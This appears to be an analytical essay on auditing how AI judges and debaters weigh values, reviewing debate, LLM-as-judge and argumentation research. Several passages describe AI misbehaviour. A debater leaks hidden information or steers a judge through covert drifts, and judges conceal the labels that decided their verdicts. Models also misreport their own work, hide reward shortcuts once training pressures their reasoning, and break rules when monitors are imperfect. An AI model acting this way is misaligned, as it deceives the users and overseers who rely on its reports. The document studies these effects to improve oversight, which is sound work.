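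A debater can use a debate for another purpose even if every claim is true and the verdict is right. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked to consider. Many sets of true arguments would win, and the rules do not determine which one the debater uses.

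Holland and colleagues analyse this in a formal debate where one side reports a probability in each round and the other can challenge it. The reporting debater shifts every estimate slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. If the shift is small enough, each report can survive a challenge and the shifts hardly affect who wins. But the information they reveal grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of rounds, until the transcript has revealed a substantial share of what it could.

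Their partial remedy lets the challenger object to a steady drift across several rounds. Looking at a window of *W* rounds can detect shifts about √*W* times smaller, but it gives the judge more work. This limits one strategy in a model where the debaters report numbers, and it would not detect a biased choice of evidence in ordinary language.

The same behaviour is possible in Ruth's debate. The debater arguing for the move could win with true claims while dwelling on the weekends when her brother failed to visit, leading Ruth to blame him for the falls. The five-part scheme leaves less room for such asides than free text does, but the debater still chooses which circumstances to describe. The critical questions test whether those circumstances are true and whether they support the action, and the missed visits could pass both tests.

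## What experiments show about judges given structured arguments

The format in Ruth's case assumes that software can combine arguments at least as well as a judge who simply reads them, and that the judge can settle disputes of fact. Researchers have tested these assumptions separately, and have also tested how much the judge's ethical outlook and the order of speaking can change a verdict. Almost all of this evidence comes from debates in which nobody stated a value ordering.

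### Whether a graph improves the verdict

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, had models predict the outcomes of real debates. Their six datasets contain 2,186 yes-or-no items, such as whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, whether a Reddit reply changed someone's mind, and whether one side of a public debate won over more of the audience. Their method has five steps:

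1. For each speaker, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes an argument for or against the proposed outcome from that speaker's point of view.
2. It then writes two more arguments per speaker, one supporting and one attacking an argument from step 1.
3. It scores each argument, and separately scores the link between the argument and its target.
4. A decision model, which returns probabilities for preset answers instead of text, gives the outcome a starting score.
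5. The DF-QuAD rule combines all the scores, and the prediction is yes if the result is at least 0.5.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.64% |
| DeepSeek, reading the arguments as text | 73.92% |
| DeepSeek, answering directly | 74.38% |
| Full method, but with a neutral starting score | 74.75% |
| DeepSeek, reading the graph with all its scores | 75.07% |
| Majority of five direct answers | 76.44% |
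| Decision model alone | 76.99% |
| Full method | 78.41% |

The best test of the formal rule compares the full method with DeepSeek reading the graph, because both had the same arguments, scores and starting estimate. The full method scored 3.3 points higher. DeepSeek scored below the 76.99% it would have got by ignoring the arguments and copying the starting estimate. This supports letting software apply a value ordering instead of asking a judge to keep it in mind.

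The evidence that the arguments themselves help is weaker. With a neutral starting score, the method did about as well as asking DeepSeek directly. With an informed starting score, it beat the decision model by a net 31 items, 22 of them Supreme Court cases, but a majority vote over five direct answers did better on those cases (83.6% against 81.0%). The arguments mainly helped when the decision model was unsure. Where it was at least 80% confident, the method corrected 25 of its mistakes and introduced 33 new ones, so it would make sense to use the graph only when the model is unsure.

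ArgLLM, which computes an answer from arguments the model writes for and against a claim, did much worse than direct answering. In this test, it used a neutral starting score and a single score for each argument and its link. Han and colleagues' method scored 72.37% under the same two restrictions, so more than half of the gap between the two systems probably comes from building the arguments around the actual speakers.

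These datasets mostly record who won or who persuaded an audience, which may have little to do with who was right. In one debate, on whether sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, the side in favour gained 19 points of audience support and the side against lost 4. The decision model gave the side in favour a score of 0.385, and the full method raised it to 0.526 because of two rebuttals, which argued that the other side's emotional anecdotes would not win over undecided voters. Those rebuttals are relevant to predicting who would win, but not to whether sport should allow drugs. A value ordering might have helped, since the result depended on what the audience cared about, but the researchers did not use one.

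Their other method, for checking facts against web pages, is more like a VAF. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. Software computes the grounded extension, and a model reads the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted passages before answering. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it described a tear caused by vomiting. The article's text had the higher credibility score, and the model correctly answered no.

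On a dataset of conflicting web pages, the model got 78.2% right with neither the scores nor the list, 78.5% with the scores alone, 76.7% with the list alone and 80.3% with both. The differences are small, but they suggest that a judge given a list of accepted arguments should also see the preferences that produced it.

### Whether models can apply the rule themselves

If a model could apply a formal rule just by reading a debate, nobody would need to draw a graph of it. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), using debates that already had graphs, including the jury's arguments in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. They removed the arrows, gave four models the arguments as a plain list, and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. They then compared each model's ranking with the one from QuAD, a gradual rule closely related to DF-QuAD.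 In the table, 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Debate | Simple instruction | Three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 19 online debates (13 arguments on average) | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Play, act with 11 arguments | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Play, act with 33 arguments | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Play, act with 39 arguments | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The models are old (GPT-4o is the best known), and current ones may do much better. The test was also unfair to them, because they were told to consider logical strength as well, and doing so would sometimes lead a model to depart from the QuAD ranking. QuAD gave every argument the same base score of 0.5, so a silly argument that nobody answered would stay at 0.5 and rank above a good one that someone had objected to.

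A VAF without cycles would make a cleaner test, because a researcher could simply count how many arguments the model wrongly accepted or rejected.

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 without a formal rule, and compared the results with ratings from 15 people per speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches written by GPT-2, a much older model, about 1.5 on average, almost two points less than people did. If a system accepts only arguments above a fixed score, lower scores can change the verdict even when the judge ranks the arguments correctly. The raters judged only whether each text was a good opening speech for its side, so their ratings don't measure whether the policy it supports is good.

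### Changing the judge's ethical system

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) comes closest to testing how a judge's values affect a debate. In its system, CHAL, each debater keeps a list of claims, assumptions and evidence, with a strength for each. The debaters challenge each other's entries, and an adjudicator scores both sides of every exchange on logic and on ethics. If neither side leads by enough, the exchange is unresolved. After each round, the debaters must weaken entries they failed to defend.

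In the experiment, an Empiricist debated the question "Does free will exist?" with a Supernaturalist, who believed in a non-physical soul. o4-mini played both debaters and the adjudicator. Ethics scores followed a Kantian system based on duties and respect for persons. The researchers ran ten debates of five rounds in each setting, always from the same opening positions.

| Adjudicator's scores | Debates won by Empiricist | Debates won by Supernaturalist | Unresolved exchanges | Final strength (Empiricist, Supernaturalist) |
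|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 7.8% | 0.46, 0.35 |
| Half logic, half ethics | 10 | 0 | 11.8% | 0.49, 0.37 |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 (including one tie) | 73.2% | 0.52, 0.52 |

The winner changed when only ethics counted, although the two positions finished equally strong. Most exchanges had no ethical content, so the adjudicator left nearly three-quarters of them unresolved. Giving ethics half the weight did not help the Supernaturalist at all, because most exchanges got neutral ethics scores and logic still decided them. Readers can therefore learn little from a value's weight unless they also know how often that value came up.

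Ethics is also a strange basis for deciding whether free will exists. In one exchange, the Empiricist said that the unexplained variation in some brain recordings was measurement noise, not evidence of free choice. The adjudicator scored this defence 0.8 for logic, against 0.6 for the challenge, and wrote that the defence had resolved the objection. But the adjudicator gave the defence only 0.3 for ethics, against 0.5 for the challenge, on the grounds that denying free will undermines human autonomy. Both sides averaged 0.55, and the exchange was recorded as unresolved.

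Giovannelli and Kent consider this sensitivity to the adjudicator's values intended, since the adjudicator decides only which position is most defensible by a given standard. But whether a signal is noise does not depend on what we want. The exchange shows that a model judge's factual rulings can reflect wishful thinking when one score combines facts and values. A debate format should collect the judge's factual rulings before revealing the value ordering.

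The experiment varied the judge's whole ethical system, and we can't tell from a judge being Kantian how they would rank Ruth's father's safety against his independence. The adjudicators also judged different debates, because their rulings changed the debaters' positions and therefore what the debaters said next. The experiment is good evidence that a judge's standards can reverse a result, but with one topic and ten debates per setting, it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

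### Changing the order of speaking

The procedure can matter as much as the judge's outlook. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame, without a separate judge, for up to four rounds, stopping when they agreed. In the parallel version, the models answered each round at the same time, while in the sequential version each model saw the answers given earlier in that round.

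When Claude and GPT answered in parallel, they agreed in the first round on 66% of dilemmas. Agreement rose to nearly 90% when Claude went first and GPT could see its answer, but fell to about 40% when GPT went first. Seeing GPT's verdict therefore seems to have made Claude less likely to share it.

GPT rarely changed its verdict in parallel debates, but earlier votes strongly influenced it in sequential ones. In parallel debates, it changed its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. In sequential debates, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose it by about 9. The odds were multiplied by about 5 for Gemini, and by about 1 for Claude, meaning earlier votes had no effect on Claude.

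Speaking order also affected the final verdicts when all three models took part. When GPT went first and Claude last, more than 70% of debates ended with a verdict that the person who wrote the post was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude went second.

The models are out of date, and the researchers ran each debate only once, so some individual verdicts would change on a rerun. Those changes would not explain such a large difference in agreement. The debates were about moral questions without known answers, so the finding applies directly to panels of AI judges. Each judge should record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

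The researchers also had another model label the values in each explanation. In parallel debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with only 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. Shared values may have brought the models to agree, or a model that changed its verdict may then have adopted the other side's reasons. When the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, the models cited that value 20% to 40% more often, but the debates proceeded largely as before. Instructions about values may affect a judge's explanations more than its verdicts.

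### Debates with known answers

Experiments with known answers are relevant to the stage of a value debate where the judge rules on facts, though we can't use them to decide how to rank values. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true claim in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three turns of up to 100 words.

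The researchers recruited 507 people across several experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is modest, and about half of it could come from people losing faith in a mistaken belief, since guessing would score 50%.

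Groups of people did better by voting than by discussing the debate. When the researchers combined individual judgements and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. A panel in a value debate could therefore vote on each factual dispute without discussion. Voting may not work for ordering the values, because majority votes may not produce a ranking.

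AI judges started with much higher accuracy, but debate helped some and harmed others:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude could be chance (p = 0.068), but the other two changes were statistically significant. In other versions, the researchers instructed the judge to hold a false general belief about the topic. Claude then got 13.1% right before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, which is still far worse than guessing. An instruction about what to believe can evidently override the arguments. A judge's view of the facts might also be overridden by an instruction about what to value, which is another reason to keep the two stages apart.

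Discussion among AI judges mostly led them to follow the majority. In seven-judge panels of copies of one model, 16.5% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models with different personas, 11.1% abandoned a right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one. If a panel of models must discuss the facts, it should not consist of copies of one model.

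*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why debate works for some AI judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, debate raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the proposer. It made no real difference in the other two.

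In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts from one of the judges in those two, gpt-oss-20B. Without a critic, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of them. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and had begun to summarise the critic's claims instead. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

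The point about checking should also apply to factual disputes in a value debate, and critical questions could give the judge a list of things to check. But no critic can know better than Ruth's father how much he values his independence, so requiring the critic to know more than the judge makes no sense for his ranking.

Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. This may well not hold in a case like Ruth's. A judge can test a critic's claim about a computer program by working through the program, but Ruth's judge needed the other debater's reply to see why an alarm pendant would not help her father. The researchers leave open whether their results extend beyond tasks with checkable answers.

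In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a collaborative alternative to debate. Two models that disagreed about an expert-level question looked for the crux, the specific premise or step behind their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A much weaker model then gave the final verdict. On the 620 questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer, the judges' accuracy averaged 62.1% with this method, 57.0% when they read separate arguments from both models, and 49.2% with debate.

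The judge contributed very little to this success. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always taking the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than the new method. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are honest, which oversight is supposed to check.

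Looking for the crux would still be useful in a value debate, because it could show whether the two sides disagree about a fact or about how to rank values. The models can try to agree on a fact, but their agreement on a ranking would not settle the question, because they are not the ones who would live in the care home. The Reddit experiment also suggests that one model might agree only because the other spoke first.

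### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave judges the same contested debates with and without a stated value ordering, and a limited search found no other study that did. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) cites Bench-Capon's work, but it measures how AI-generated debates distribute their appeals to different values. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model judges often changed their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, even for the same question, and that writing out the criteria first made the judges much more consistent. Stating a value ordering might also make judges more consistent, but this evidence is indirect because a list of criteria need not specify which one takes priority when they conflict.

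The experiment would be fairly easy to run. The debates should already be finished, so that the judge cannot influence what the debaters say, as CHAL's adjudicator did. Different judges would then receive:

- the transcript alone
- the transcript and an ordering of values that play no part in the debate
- the transcript and an ordering of the values at stake
- the transcript, that same ordering and the argument graph

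The irrelevant ordering is a control, in case any extra instruction makes judges more careful. In another condition, judges would rule only on the facts, and software would apply the ordering.

Researchers could measure how often judges with the same value ordering agree, since there would be no right answers to count. Detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 80% would take roughly 300 debates per condition, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen have already published debates on 1,000 dilemmas. Agreement alone is not enough, because judges told to put safety first might all favour whichever side mentions safety most.

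The researchers should therefore also change the ordering and see whether the verdict changes only when it should. In Ruth's case, ranking independence above safety should change the verdict from moving to staying. If safety stays first, swapping independence and savings should not change the verdict. The judge's rulings on the facts, such as whether the pendant would have helped, should be the same under every ordering.

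The comparison with software matters most for deciding whether the formal method is worth using. If judges who see only the transcript and the ordering nearly always reach the same verdict as the software, they do not need the graph to decide the case, though readers might still want it to check the decision.

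## Finding out which values decided an answer

Suppose a model tells Ruth that her father should move into a care home because his safety matters more than his independence. An auditor could check whether that preference settles the dispute as the model describes it, whether it fits the model's verdicts in other cases, and whether it influenced the answer. The first check requires only a graph of the arguments and a ranking of the values, and the second requires only a record of past verdicts, but the third requires experiments on the model. A model could pass the first two checks even if its stated values had no influence on the answer.

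### Which preference decided the verdict

The simplest test is to reverse one preference, leave the others alone and recompute the verdict. If the verdict changes, that preference was decisive. Take the audience that ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, and therefore chooses speed cameras. C1 and C2 are the arguments for cameras from life and compliance, E1 and E2 are the matching arguments for driver education, and N1 and N2 are the objections from privacy and cost. Four values make six pairs:

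| Preference reversed | What changes in the graph | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| budget over life | N2 no longer defeats E1 | tie between cameras and education |
| life over freedom | N1 now defeats C1 | do neither |
| freedom over compliance | N1 no longer defeats C2 | cameras, with compliance as a second reason |
| budget over compliance | N2 no longer defeats E2, but C1 still does | cameras |
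| life over compliance | some attacks between cameras and education change, but N2 still defeats E1 and E2 | cameras |
| budget over freedom | nothing | cameras |

Only the preferences for budget over life and for life over freedom are decisive, so a complete justification would mention both. The Government will not pay for education even to save lives, but it accepts a loss of privacy to save them.

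The test has a problem when two values are not adjacent in the ranking, because reversing only the preference between them creates a cycle. For example, reversing budget over compliance leaves budget over life, life over freedom, freedom over compliance, and compliance over budget, which no audience could hold as a ranking. An auditor should therefore also try moving one value to a new place. Moving compliance to the top reverses three preferences, none of which changed the result when reversed alone, and produces a tie between cameras and education.

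Reversing one preference at a time can also fail to show which preferences decided the answer. If Ruth's father ranks safety last, independence and savings are each enough to decide against the move. Reversing either preference alone leaves him at home, because the other objection still succeeds. The result would be that no preference appears to matter, although his ranking settled the question. The remedy is to find the smallest group of reversals that changes the verdict, which here contains two.

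Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a stricter test, from earlier work by Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon, that considers all audiences. A preference is *critical* for an argument if some audience with that preference accepts the argument and no audience with the opposite preference does. Ranking life over freedom is critical for C1, the argument that cameras save lives. It is not critical for the policy of installing cameras, because an audience that ranked budget first, then compliance, freedom and life would install them to enforce the law. Recomputing the verdict for one audience is quick, but searching all audiences can be slow, as it was for acceptance.

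Numerical scores need a different test, since a small change in a weight can matter without reversing any preference. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives every support or attack a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. It then calculates how fast the final score changes as each weight changes. Suppose cameras have a base score of 0.5, with a life argument of strength 0.8 in favour and a privacy argument of strength 0.6 against, both at full weight. Under DF-QuAD, the final score for cameras is 0.6. It changes at a rate of 0.4 for the weight on life and −0.3 for the weight on privacy, so cutting the weight on life by a quarter would return the score to 0.5.

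Yin and colleagues use these rates to adjust the weights step by step until an argument reaches a chosen strength, and report that this works well on artificial graphs. They aim to let users contest results they disagree with. A developer who wanted a particular answer could use the same procedure to find weights that produce it, so an auditor should ask where the weights came from.

### Which rankings fit a set of verdicts

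Researchers in AI and law have long inferred value preferences from decisions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon trace this work to a 1993 paper by Donald Berman and Carole Hafner, who argued that when earlier cases supply arguments for both sides, a court should choose the side that better serves the purposes of the law. Later researchers derived value preferences from past cases and applied them to new ones. Their standard examples are disputes over wild animals.

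In Pierson v Post, the fox-hunting case, two arguments attack each other. One is that pursuit alone does not give the hunter possession, which keeps the law clear. The other is that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, which encourages the useful activity of hunting vermin. The court accepted the first argument, so it must have ranked clarity in the law above encouraging useful activity.

The same reasoning works for any attack, provided that the value labels are fixed and the ranking is complete. If an attack between arguments with different values succeeds, the attacker's value must rank higher, and if it fails, the target's must. An attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds under the defeat rule, so if one fails, no ranking is consistent with the record. If no such attack fails, some ranking fits the record if and only if the preferences inferred from the other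 attacks contain no cycle.

In Young v Hitchens (1844), an English fisherman had almost closed his net when a rival went in through the gap and took the fish. The argument that this was unfair competition promoted economic activity, while the reply that courts should not regulate competition promoted judicial restraint. The reply succeeded, so judicial restraint must rank above economic activity.

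The two cases together involve four values, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Pierson rules out half of these rankings and Young rules out half of the rest, leaving six. Some of the six place restraint above clear law and others place it below, so we cannot use them to predict the outcome of a case that depends on which of those two values ranks higher.

Ghen v Rich (1881) was such a case. A whaler in Massachusetts harpooned a whale that later washed ashore, where another man found and sold it. The whaler relied on a custom of the trade, and the court thought it should not overturn an established convention. This argument from restraint defeated the argument from clear law that the whaler had never possessed the whale. Restraint must therefore rank above clear law, which leaves three orderings.

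Atkinson and Bench-Capon's account of Young leaves only one of these orderings: restraint, then economic activity, then clear law, then useful activity. They say that the fact of competition, whose value is economic activity, defeated the argument that the fisherman's efforts had nearly succeeded, whose value is clear law.

There is good reason to doubt this result, because the decisions came from courts in New York, England and Massachusetts over 76 years, and those courts need not have shared a ranking of values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon themselves note that attitudes to regulating competition swing back and forth, so a later court might overturn Young.

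The inference also depends on knowing which argument persuaded the court. In Keeble v Hickergill (1707), a man maliciously fired guns to scare ducks away from a pond, and the court found for the pond's tenant. Some researchers think the tenant won because catching ducks was his livelihood, which would mean the court ranked economic activity above clear law. Others think he won because he was on his own land, which would mean the court ranked property rights above clear law.

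An auditor has the same difficulty with a language model, because a verdict shows which side won but often not which attacks succeeded. Unlike a legal historian, though, an auditor can write new cases with only two values at stake and ask the model for a verdict on each.

Some sets of verdicts fit no ranking at all. Suppose a model says that:

- a landlord should not put a camera in a shared hallway after a burglary (privacy over safety)
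- a daughter should take the car keys from her father, whose sight is failing (safety over autonomy)
- a woman may publish a memoir that reveals her brother's addiction (autonomy over privacy)

These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the three values could produce all three verdicts. Yet many people would agree with each verdict. A driver with poor sight endangers strangers, but a tenant who dislikes cameras does not, and "privacy" covers both the tenants' comings and goings and the brother's medical history, so the cycle may show only that the labels are too coarse. It might also come from random variation, so the auditor should ask each question several times before drawing a conclusion.

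Splitting a value would remove the cycle, but this can be done for any cycle, so the auditor needs a reason for the split that does not depend on the verdicts. A good check is to define the narrower values, use them to predict the model's verdicts on new cases, and see whether the predictions hold.

For large samples, requiring an exact fit is too strict, because one stray verdict can create a cycle. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, count wins instead. They took 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option. They then grouped the values under four headings and asked three models to choose an option. Their winning rate for value *i* against value *j* is

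R(i, j) = (times the model chose *i* over *j*) / (dilemmas in which *i* and *j* conflict)

and a value's overall score is its average rate against the other three. All three models tended to put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection.

The labels look fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 800 of them and both accepted 92%, although they reviewed GPT-4o's answers and explanations rather than choosing labels from scratch. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the models' choices unchanged.

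It is less clear whether the winning rate measures a value preference. If people who ask about changing jobs usually have good practical reasons to leave, a model that simply gave sound advice would appear to favour growth. An average can also hide a cycle. If value A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three values average 50%. An auditor should therefore publish the pairwise rates as well as the averages.

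### When circumstances change the ranking

A model might also have good reason to rank values differently in different circumstances. Sadowski and Chudziak give the example of a safety argument that defeats a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. They represent this with a list, for each context, of the attacks that succeed there. Their test asks whether one assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ranking for each context, could produce the whole record. The auditor does not need to supply any value labels:

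1. Start by giving every argument its own value.
2. For each context, work out the preferences that the record forces. If some of them form a cycle, the arguments in that cycle must share a value, so merge their values.
3. If an attack between two arguments that now share a value fails in any context, stop, because no assignment fits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to merge.

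Every merge is forced, so the program never has to try alternatives, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the record.

Suppose three arguments attack each other in a circle, X → Y → Z → X. During an incident all three attacks succeed, so the arguments must share a value. During routine planning X's attack on Y fails, which is impossible if X and Y share a value. A ranking of values can explain either context alone, but no single assignment of values to the arguments can explain both.

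The share of random records that fit falls quickly as the number of contexts or arguments grows. With three arguments, it is 54.9% for one context, 10.5% for two and 1.5% for three. With five arguments and two contexts, it is 0.003%. Sadowski and Chudziak stress that random sampling gives "a null model, not a model of applications", and that their figures do not cover arguments extracted from real text. An auditor can infer that a model whose verdicts fit is probably not answering at random, but cannot use these figures to estimate how often real models would fit.

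Verdicts can fit a ranking perfectly even if values played no part in them. A judge that always favoured the more expert-sounding argument would fit a ranking of degrees of apparent expertise. The test also allows a different ranking in every context, so passing it is no evidence of stable priorities. It is useful only when the same arguments meet repeatedly. The verdicts on the hallway, the car keys and the memoir would pass easily, because each dispute has its own arguments and the program could give each argument a separate value.

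### Whether the stated values caused the answer

A ranking of values can fit a model's verdicts without having produced them. To find out what caused an answer, the auditor has to change something and see whether the answer changes. The table shows three changes to Ruth's question, assuming the model recommended moving her father and said safety mattered more than independence.

| Change | Expected answer if the stated reason was the real one | Main weakness |
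|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to rank independence first | stay | The model may obey the new ranking without having used the old one |
| Leave out his two falls, which support the safety argument | stay, or at least fewer recommendations to move | The model may assume that a man of 84 is likely to fall |
| Replace "father" with "mother" | move | This finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test |

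Changing the order of the values most directly tests whether a model can apply a ranking, but it is weak evidence about what decided the original answer. Removing an argument gives better evidence about a reason the model stated. If the model recommends the care home just as often when the falls are left out, its safety argument was probably not needed, though the model may have had another reason that was enough by itself. Varying details that should not matter is the best way to find influences the model did not mention.

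Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the auditor should ask each version many times and compare the rates. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in recommendations to move would take roughly 80 runs of each version.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, vary the advocate to measure how much a model's verdict depends on who argued the case. They chose 15 legal questions on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and others acted as judges. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers. The researchers point out that a judge should be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins.

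This design would suit a value audit if the auditor kept the arguments and their values the same and varied only how well the advocate expressed them. Otherwise, a better advocate may win by raising a better argument, which is a legitimate reason to change a verdict. If the verdict changes when only the expression does, the ranking of values did not decide it alone.

Other experiments show that model judges can leave out what influenced them. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They added labels such as "written by a human expert" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped them. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o's choices changed like this:

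| Labels compared | First answer chosen with the favoured label | First answer chosen after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 against 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| expert against unknown source | 62% | 44% |
| human against unknown source | 54% | 47% |

The smaller differences could be due to chance with only 100 pairs, but the effect of the date is large. Neither model mentioned a label in any explanation. They wrote instead about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

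Marioriyad and colleagues say that a faithful judge should ignore the labels. That seems too strong for labels of expertise, since an expert's answer to a factual question may deserve more trust. A judge that uses the label but attributes its verdict to the prose is much harder to excuse. The models were told to give only a short reason, which might explain why some answers omitted the labels, but not why none mentioned them. In an audit of values, the same technique could show whether "a doctor wrote this" influences the verdict more than the value the doctor's argument appeals to.

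Even the values a model states can depend on the format of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of small open models. For short answers, they inferred value preferences from the models' choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. For long answers, they asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference, used GPT-4o to label the values in them, and ranked values higher if they tended to appear earlier. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly.

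Some of that mismatch may come from using two different measures. But Nair and Wang also compared long answers with one another on the same measure, and again found mostly weak correlations. Preferences from 5-argument answers matched those from longer answers poorly, while those from 10-argument and 20-argument answers were closer to each other. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences made them only modestly more consistent. The models were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and automation.

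Current models may be more consistent than these. Still, an auditor who wants to know how a model weighs values in 500-word advice should collect 500-word advice, because a multiple-choice test may give a different ranking.

### What training does to stated reasons

Henselmans and colleagues found that models' written reasoning and their justifications often used different argumentation schemes. The reasoning can leave things out too, though it seems a better source than a justification because the model writes it before answering. In the work behind Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put the correct answer into the question as a hint. According to Marioriyad and colleagues, the models often followed the hint, but their reasoning rarely acknowledged it.

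A model may omit a value that influenced its answer without planning to deceive anyone. *why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum post that mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, looks at models that misreport the work they have done. Their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, and a typical example is just "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open whether the cause is deceptive intent or a habit that happens to mislead. An auditor who finds no mention of a value in the reasoning therefore can't conclude that the value had no influence.

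Training can make these omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing run in which training put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The results concern shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task:

- The reasoning used terms associated with shortcuts 61% less often by the end of training.
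- Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

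The same thing could happen to stated values. Suppose a developer penalises justifications that mention the cost of care, because users find them cold. The model might stop weighing cost, or it might keep weighing cost but write about dignity instead. Both would avoid the penalty, but only the second would mislead Ruth.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not completely remove the problem. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule gains 10 points and the monitor imposes a 50-point penalty one time in ten, the agent gains 5 points on average by breaking it. Training then favours an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle. Baum argues that a similar incentive can favour motivated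 reasoning even if the reward never depends directly on the reasoning. The argument is theoretical but plausible, since training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to rewarded actions.

Developers need to train justifications, because readers need them to be clear and accurate, but they can avoid rewarding a justification for the values it mentions. It would be better to reward stated preferences that predict the model's verdicts when someone changes the case. If the model says that safety outweighed independence, it should be less willing to recommend the care home when the safety risk is smaller. Researchers would have to test this reward carefully, since a model could learn to adjust its verdicts to match a convenient explanation. Developers should also keep some of the model's reasoning free of any such reward, so that auditors can compare it with the justification.

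### What an audit record should contain

A useful record lets another person recompute the verdict and repeat the experiments. For Ruth's question, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question, model version, settings, answer length and number of runs | Ruth's full question, asked 80 times, with every answer kept |
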